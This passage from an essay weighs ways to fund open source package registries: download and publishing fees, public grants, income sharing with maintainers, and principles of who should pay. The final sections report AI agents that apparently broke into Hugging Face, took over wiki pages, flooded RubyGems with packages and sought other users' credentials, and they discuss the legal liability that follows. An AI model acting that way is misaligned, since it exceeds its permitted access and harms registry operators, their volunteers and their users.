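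The Eclipse Foundation also has more than 100 staff, including lawyers, and a commercial subsidiary in Germany that negotiates the contracts. The Python Software Foundation has one infrastructure engineer, who could hardly guarantee support around the clock. A smaller foundation would have to hire people before it had any paying customers.

Relying on a few customers is also risky. If three companies provide most of the income, losing one could hurt as much as losing a large sponsor. Those customers might demand features that suit only themselves, although Milinkovich says many value the foundation because none of their competitors controls it.

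A registry can instead sell a separate product and use the profit to run the free service. Packagist's company does this with private hosting for PHP packages. npm also tried this, and in 2015 began charging $7 a month for each developer who used private packages, according to a history by Vivian Voss. At that price, npm would have needed almost 60,000 paying developers to bring in $5 million a year. It ran into serious financial trouble and GitHub bought it in 2020, so this model depends on how well the other product sells.

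### Fees for downloads and for publishing

A fee per download seems the most direct way to make heavy users pay, but they can easily avoid most of it by caching packages. The data-analysis fleet that Sonatype described fetched the same thousand packages 80 million times a week. At $40 to $64 per million downloads, its owner would owe between $166,000 and $266,000 a year. If a cache removed 98.9 per cent of requests, as Bitrise's did, the bill would fall to between $1,800 and $2,900.

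A download fee can reduce waste or provide a steady income, but it is unlikely to do both for long. If customers set up caches to avoid the fee, the registry's servers would handle much less traffic, but the registry would be almost as short of money as before. Its staff would still have to review malware and answer publishers. If it raised the fee to make up the lost income, more customers would set up caches.

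A fee might still help companies notice wasteful downloads. *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* describes a department store where a team of 60 developers generated more traffic than all the world's cable modem users, because misconfigured React Native builds bypassed the company's cache. A bill would have alerted the store to the mistake much sooner than an occasional failed build did.

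Winser also considered charging customers once for each package. Maintainers would then expect a share, and the registry would need staff to deal with payments and complaints. Open source licences would also let customers give copies to everyone else. Subscriptions have a similar weakness, since one paying company can download packages for many others.

Charging publishers would tie the fee more closely to the work a registry does. PyPI received 3.9 million files in 2025, so a charge of $1 per file would raise $3.9 million if the number of uploads stayed the same. The charge would also deter spam: at that rate, publishing the 169,538 token-farming packages on npm would have cost at least $169,538.

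Most publishers give their work away, and many would resent being charged to publish it. A Python release for several operating systems may contain 20 files. At $1 per file, a volunteer would owe $20 for every security fix and might delay fixes to publish several together. A worm such as Shai-Hulud would also run up the bills of maintainers whose tokens it had stolen.

Winser's main worry is fragmentation. A company that disliked the fee could set up its own registry, probably with worse security, and every user of its software would have to find and trust that registry. A fee limited to large commercial publishers would cause less harm. Sonatype's publishing limits are a step towards such a fee, because they apply mainly to the heaviest publishers.

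### Public money

The German government already pays for some of this work through the Sovereign Tech Fund. Winser credits that fund and Alpha-Omega with a disturbingly large part of the work that keeps the registries running and improves their security.

The case for funding registries with public money resembles the case for public roads. Nearly every company and public office uses software that depends on these registries, and billing each organization would be very complicated. Taxes also prevent free riding within a country, but not between countries. A registry that Germany helps to secure is equally safe for users in Japan or Brazil, whose governments pay nothing.

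Political conditions can make a grant unusable. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation turned down a $1.5 million grant that the US National Science Foundation had recommended for it. The money would have paid for tools to check every new PyPI upload for malware. The grant's terms barred recipients from running programmes that promote diversity, equity and inclusion, and they covered all of the foundation's activities, not only the funded work. The government could also have reclaimed money the foundation had already spent. A commercial customer might also make awkward demands, but it would be unlikely to restrict an organisation's unrelated work.

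Public grants usually pay for projects with an end date. They can fund building a malware scanner, but they are less suitable for paying someone to respond to its alerts for the next ten years.

### Sharing registry income with maintainers

A well-funded registry would still have little to offer if the people who write its packages stopped maintaining them. Laurie Voss, a co-founder of npm who blogs as Seldo, proposes in *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to* (Seldo, 2026) that registries charge companies for supplying them with packages and automatically pass a share of the money to the maintainers.

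The argument starts from the failure of other methods. A 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers, found that 60 per cent of maintainers are unpaid. Charging through the software's licence has not worked either. When the companies behind Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis adopted more restrictive licences, others continued developing the last free version of each separately. Elasticsearch and Redis later returned to open source licences. Seldo concludes that software anyone may use for free always wins the most users.

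Companies do pay at the next stage, when they buy tools from sellers such as Docker, Sonatype and JFrog to store, manage and deliver packages. The proposal would redirect part of that spending without asking anyone to donate.

It is unclear whether registries could withstand competition better than licences did. Winser points out that starting a poor alternative registry costs almost nothing and that people have repeatedly gone elsewhere when a registry tried to exploit its position. Open VSX exists because Microsoft restricted access to its marketplace. But registries have advantages licences lack, since install tools use them by default and their staff remove malware. A competitor could copy every package in a few weeks but would take much longer to earn the same trust.

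Dividing the money would be harder than collecting it. If payments were based on downloads, the data-analysis fleet's 80 million weekly requests would have earned money for the maintainers of a thousand packages, even though nobody was using those packages more. Payments based on dependencies would reward people who publish packages that list one another as dependencies, as the token farmers did. Real money would attract more people like them, and the registry would need more staff to catch them.

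If the registry passed half of its income on to maintainers, it would also have to charge customers twice as much to pay the same number of engineers. A workable scheme might begin with a small share, paid only to maintainers of long-established packages after a person had checked them. That would leave out many newer projects, but it would be much harder to cheat.

### Cause, benefit and prevention

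People who disagree about these schemes often disagree about what makes a charge fair. One principle, familiar from pollution law, is that whoever causes a cost should pay it. Another is that whoever benefits should pay. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi favoured placing the cost on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to avoid it.

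Cause, benefit and ease of prevention can point to different payers even in a simple case. The 60 developers at the department store caused its heavy download traffic and benefited from the packages. But React Native's default settings put Maven Central's address into every build, and changing that default once would have prevented the same waste at thousands of other companies. The store should pay if the test is cause or benefit, but if the test is who could most easily have prevented the waste, much of the responsibility moves to React Native's developers, who earned nothing from the store's app.

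With agents there are more parties, and each has some connection with the cost.

| | Causes the load | Benefits | Can prevent waste or harm cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Yes, if it runs the sandboxes or sets the agent's defaults | Sells a product that needs the packages | Often, because one change can cover all its customers |
| Agent's user | Sets the task, but rarely sees the downloads | Gets the finished software | Yes on the user's own machine, hardly at all in a hosted sandbox |
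| Cloud provider | Supplies the machines, but does not choose the commands | Sells more computing as sandboxes multiply | Can offer a cache close to its machines |
| Registry | Decides what is free and where the limits are | May sell related products, as Sonatype does | Best placed to check uploads and accounts |

Charging whoever causes the traffic works well when one organisation controls the machines. It works badly for people who use an agent through a fixed monthly subscription, because they cannot see that a request to fix one bug led to 10,000 downloads. If the registry billed the AI company instead, the company could set up a cache or pass the cost on in its prices. Any such charge also requires the registry to know whose agent is making the requests, which is often impossible.

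How much a company benefits from a registry has little to do with how much it downloads. A bank may run its payment system on a library that its cache fetched once, while a careless start-up fetches the same library a million times for a product with no customers. A charge based on benefit would include careful companies that use caches. A fee per programmer, such as the Open Source Pledge suggests, reflects benefit better than any count of requests. It also suits the registries' largest need, because the bank relies on their malware teams as much as the start-up does.

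The company that runs the sandboxes can usually prevent repeated downloads most cheaply, but PyPI is better placed to catch malicious uploads because it can check a file once for everyone, while millions of users would have to repeat the same check. Under a strict reading of Calabresi's principle, PyPI should then bear the cost of malware that gets through, but a nonprofit with no income from downloads can't hire more people in response. It makes more sense for the registry to do the checking and for its large users to pay for it.

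There is a case for combining several charges. A yearly fee for companies above a certain size could pay for staff, and a price or a firm limit on very heavy traffic could encourage caching. An AI company whose agents break into a registry or flood it with packages should pay for the clean-up separately, since neither charge would reflect the cost of the incident.

### Liability for what agents do

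California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot".

Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack matters because a company must generally take reasonable care against harm it should expect. OpenAI's agents had taken over wiki pages in May, two months before the break-in, and had probably flooded RubyGems. If staff knew about either by July, the state's argument is much stronger. If they did not notice, OpenAI can say it had no warning, but the state can reply that a company testing its agents' hacking ability should have been watching them.

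OpenAI probably can't avoid liability by arguing that the agents acted on their own. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop or use an AI system from citing its autonomy as a defence in civil cases. They can still dispute whether they were careless or whether the system caused the damage.

A victory for the state might not help Hugging Face cover its costs, because civil penalties normally go to the government. Hugging Face could bring its own case or negotiate, as it did when it asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power. A registry in the same position would have several possible claims, but none would be easy to pursue.

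The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows victims of some computer intrusions to sue if their losses reach $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. If the response to the RubyGems flood took 160 hours, as in the earlier guess, it would have cost $16,000 at $100 an hour. That exceeds the threshold, but a court might not count volunteers' unpaid time.

Intent is the harder problem, because the act mainly covers people who knowingly or intentionally gain access without permission, and it excludes claims for negligently designed software. Courts have not settled how this applies to a company whose agent broke in without being instructed to. Publishing 2,000 packages from accounts that RubyGems allowed anyone to open might not count as unauthorised access. The agents' attempts to obtain other users' credentials would be a better basis for a claim.

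A registry could also sue for interference with its property. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected such a claim over mass emails that had taken up employees' time but had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired their operation. That ruling weakens a registry's case, because a flood of packages mainly takes up people's time. SourceHut would have a stronger claim against the operators of the crawlers that caused its outages, if it could identify them.

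RubyGems would first have to prove that the agents belonged to OpenAI. A lawsuit could help, because a court can order a company to search its logs and hand over the results. But a contested case would probably cost far more than $16,000, so a small nonprofit has little reason to sue over a single incident.

A registry has even weaker grounds to sue over ordinary downloads. It invites the public to install packages, so an agent that does so 10,000 times has usually broken no rule unless the registry has set one against it. Liability therefore cannot replace fees as a source of regular income.

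Contracts could make it easier to recover clean-up costs. A registry could require anyone who opens a publishing account for an agent to name the company responsible and agree to pay a fixed clean-up charge if the agent floods the service. The Linux Foundation working group already plans to draft standard terms for registries and could include such a clause. An agent that ignored its restrictions might give a false name, but a company that wanted to keep its legitimate accounts would have a reason to admit responsibility and pay.
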